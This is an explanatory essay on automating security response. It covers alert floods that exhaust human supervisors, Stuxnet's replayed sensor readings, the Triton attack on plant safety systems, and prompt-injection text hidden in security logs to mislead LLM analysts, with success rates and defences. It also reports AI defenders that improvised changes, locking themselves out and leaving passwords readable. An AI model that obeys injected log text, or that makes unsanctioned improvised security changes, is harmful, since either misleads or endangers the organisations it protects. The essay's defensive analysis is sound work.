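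When the attack is real, the cap can let it spread further. Suppose a self-spreading program has infected 100 office computers by the time the software detects it, and the number doubles every 15 minutes. Without a cap, the software isolates all 100 and the spread stops. With the cap, it isolates 50, and the other 50 keep infecting more computers until someone approves more isolations. The next table accounts for the spread slowing as fewer healthy computers remain.

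| Arrangement | Total computers infected |
|---|---|
| No cap | 100 |
| Cap, with approval after 15 minutes | 150 |
| Cap, with approval after 30 minutes | 250 |
| Cap, with approval after an hour | 800 |
| Cap, with approval after two hours | 5,500 |

The cap lets the infection spread to 50 more computers if someone answers within 15 minutes, and to more than half the company's computers if nobody answers for two hours.

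An attacker could also use up the cap by provoking 50 wrongful isolations just before releasing the program. All 100 infected computers would then keep spreading it, and about 390 would be infected after a 30-minute wait, instead of 250. The software should therefore call a person after 25 isolations, while half the cap remains. That person should raise the cap in steps, because the evidence for the next 50 isolations may also be false.

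### Exhausting the supervisor

The Tor attack also took up the time of the volunteers who ran the servers, because they had to deal with the complaints. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) compares this kind of attack, which uses up people's attention, with a traffic flood that uses up a network's capacity.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who repeatedly fails to log in to a database while slowly changing the temperature of a reactor. The failed logins set off so many alerts that operators respond too late to the temperature change. Accidental alarm floods can also hide a problem, but here the attacker chooses which alarms sound and when. The paper cites researchers who built tools to generate false alarms and showed that the tools worked against the detection program Snort.

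Suppose an attacker sets off 600 false alerts in an hour and one real alert arrives among them. A single analyst takes five minutes to examine an alert.

| Method | What happens to the real alert | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue the alerts in order | It waits about 25 hours on average | Make the queue longer |
| Combine similar alerts into three groups | The analyst opens 10 of the 200 in its group, with a 5% chance of finding it | Make false alerts resemble the real one |
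| Apply a safe default once 30 alerts are waiting | The default limits the harm before anyone reads the alert | Trigger the default on purpose |

Queueing keeps every alert but may deliver the important one a day late. Grouping saves the most work and would probably separate the reactor's temperature alert from the failed logins, but it helps much less if the real attack is another login. A safe default does not depend on anyone's attention. In an office, it might require an extra login check and pause large transfers out of the company. In a plant, it might block changes to settings while the ordinary controls keep the process steady. Since an attacker can trigger the default, the organisation has to choose one it could tolerate for a day.

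An organisation can combine all three by grouping alerts first, then giving those about critical systems a separate queue with a dedicated analyst. The default would apply only if that queue grew too long. More analysts would also help, but an attacker can usually add false alerts more cheaply than a company can add staff.

Huang and Zhu propose software that makes some categories of alert less noticeable, so that operators can finish examining others. It uses the results of operators' inspections to learn which categories to play down. In simulations, this reduced the risk by as much as 20 per cent, which is useful but leaves most of it. In their model, the most destructive floods of false alarms take too many resources to be worthwhile for the attacker, but this conclusion depends on the researchers' assumptions about the resources needed to produce false alarms.

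### Stuxnet and the recorded readings

A supervisor with plenty of time can still make the wrong decision if the readings are false. Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that an early version was designed to wear out the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. Both the control room screens and the automatic alarms received the recording, so neither would have revealed the problem.

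Trend displays and cumulative sums would not have helped, because they would have used the same recording. In Blakely's tests, no detector flagged old readings replayed as live ones. Additional pressure sensors did not solve the problem either. Langner notes that they used the same products and logic as the others, so the attackers could deceive them the same way. The centrifuges also broke down often in normal use, and operators were used to seeing failed machines on their screens.

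A later version changed the centrifuges' speed instead. Langner found that it stopped the plant's own control program from running, although many accounts say it replayed recordings, as the earlier version did. With the program stopped, any display of the speed would have stayed at its last normal value. In one phase, the attack slowed the centrifuges almost to a standstill and then brought them back up to speed. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall.

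Their hearing would have given them an independent check, because the sound did not pass through the controllers that Stuxnet had altered. A display with its own sensor and wiring could provide the same check, preferably by measuring something different, such as vibration or power consumption. Someone would have to compare it with the main display regularly. Langner cautions that it is unclear how much damage Stuxnet caused, so nobody can say how much an independent check would have prevented.

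### Triton and the plant's last defence

In 2017, attackers gained access to the emergency shutdown system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Their software, Triton, could disable this safety system or make it operate unsafely, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Supervisors would have had no warning until they needed an automatic shutdown and it did not happen.

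The plant shut down safely because bugs in Triton set off the safety controllers' internal checks. This supports designing safety equipment to shut a plant down when the equipment detects a fault in itself. But the attackers could fix those bugs in a later version.

*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people who supported the safety system did not at first recognise the failures as an attack. The owner called in security specialists only after the system had failed repeatedly. The plant had not properly separated its safety network from its other networks, and had left the safety controllers open to reprogramming. An attacker who reached the ordinary controls could therefore also reach the safety system that protected against their failure, so both could fail together.

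The FBI advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks, send data out of them only through one-way connections, and sound an alarm whenever someone turns a safety controller's key to its programming position. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that contains no software, such as pressure relief valves and simple relay circuits. Nobody can reprogram a relief valve over a network, although it can stick, as one did at Three Mile Island.

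After the August attack, the intruders got back into one of the plant's file servers to find out how the company had responded. A company's incident reports and approval rules can help attackers next time, so the company needs to protect them too.

### Text written for the AI that reads it

Security records contain text that attackers wrote, such as the usernames they tried. When a language model sorts or summarises these records, attackers can use that text to give the model instructions. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, with 120 records of malicious activity in each test. The table shows how often two kinds of misleading text succeeded. The last two defences also included the warning.

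| Task and misleading text | No defence | Warn the model that the text is untrusted | Also filter suspicious phrases | Also restrict the output to fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the record; text claims authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it; text imitates the system's formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend a response; text claims authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |

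Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label, so a company that tests only those will overestimate its safety. Summaries were the most vulnerable. They often left out the attack without calling the record harmless, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these omissions. Across all tests, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6 per cent with no defence to 11.8 per cent with fixed choices.

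These results come from one model and artificial records, so the percentages may be very different for newer models. But attackers are already trying the method. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malicious software containing text aimed at AI analysis tools. The text failed against the models the researchers tried. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. The risk is greater when a model can act on what it reads. *LogJack* (2026) examines AI agents that read cloud computing logs and can run repair commands. According to the paper, outsiders can easily get text into such logs because software usually records the input that caused an error.

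In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha (2026) advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Safeguards therefore have to be outside the model. In Huynh and colleagues' system, for example, the model had no control over the response, so misleading text could not directly stop a block. But it could still mislead an administrator who read the model's explanation before approving a block. The administrator should see the original record next to the explanation, with the attacker's text clearly marked. Pandey and Bhujang would also require the model to cite the specific evidence for any judgement that a record is harmless.

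### Does automation need certainty?

In *Security Orchestration and Incident Response* (2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that "you can only automate what you're certain about". He compared security companies with US military planners of the 1990s, who expected satellites, drones and sensors to remove uncertainty from war. Afghanistan and Iraq showed that more data did not give commanders certainty or remove the need for soldiers on the ground. Schneier thought automation worked for antivirus software, firewalls, software updates and login systems because they are right almost all the time and other systems deal with their mistakes. When responding to an intrusion, however, the facts are uncertain and the opponent adapts, so he wanted software to help people respond, not replace them. His own company, by then part of IBM, sold such software.

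Schneier also predicted that computers would eventually learn to work under uncertainty and take over real-time response, perhaps within his readers' children's lifetimes. In exercises, this has started to happen much sooner. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI defender faced an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6. The defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and fully contained it after 48, and the attacker took over no computers.

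But another defender in the same research changed the login settings on its own machine after four hours and locked itself out for the rest of the exercise. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) found similar accidents across 20 experiments, including passwords left in readable files and firewall rules applied to the wrong connection. It concludes that AI defenders can create more risk than they remove when they improvise security changes instead of using tested procedures. Software can now handle some of the uncertainty that Schneier thought required people, but his warning about automating uncertain processes still applies when the software improvises.

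Schneier's requirement of certainty is too strict, because a company can reasonably isolate a laptop on doubtful evidence if waiting would do more harm. The company does need to be sure of the worst the action could do, which is easier to establish than whether an attack is real. The requirement is also too lenient, because a system that is almost always right can still be dangerous when someone else controls its input. Schneier lists login systems among the successes, but QakBot's wrong password guesses triggered their lockout rules and locked out the users those rules were meant to protect.

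### Falling back to approval

Some conditions should reduce the software's authority to act without approval. Kang and colleagues would limit it to suggestions when maintenance information is missing or out of date, and would suspend its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical system. A gap in the security logs and conflicting readings from independent instruments are also good reasons to reduce its authority.

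An attacker can cause most of these conditions. An attacker who cut off the maintenance information just before releasing a self-spreading program would force the software to wait for approval. In the earlier example, a 30-minute wait with no automatic isolations would leave about 390 computers infected, compared with 250 under the cap of 50. The attacker may also be flooding the human approver with alerts or deceiving them with false readings.

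A partial fallback gives the attacker less to gain. The company could reduce the cap from 50 to 20 isolations an hour only in the part of the network where the evidence is in doubt. A 30-minute wait would then leave about 330 computers infected, while forged evidence could cause at most 20 wrongful isolations an hour. Smaller steps, such as slowing suspicious connections or asking for another login check, could continue without approval.

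Before relying on approval, the company should measure how often a qualified person can intervene in time. Kang and colleagues propose estimating this from records of how quickly staff respond, whether the override works and who is on call. If the figure is 95 per cent during the day but 60 per cent at night, the company may need a different fallback at night. They also recommend at least two independent ways to halt the software, so that it can still be stopped if an attacker blocks one. A drill should test each of these while false alerts are arriving and one main display is wrong.
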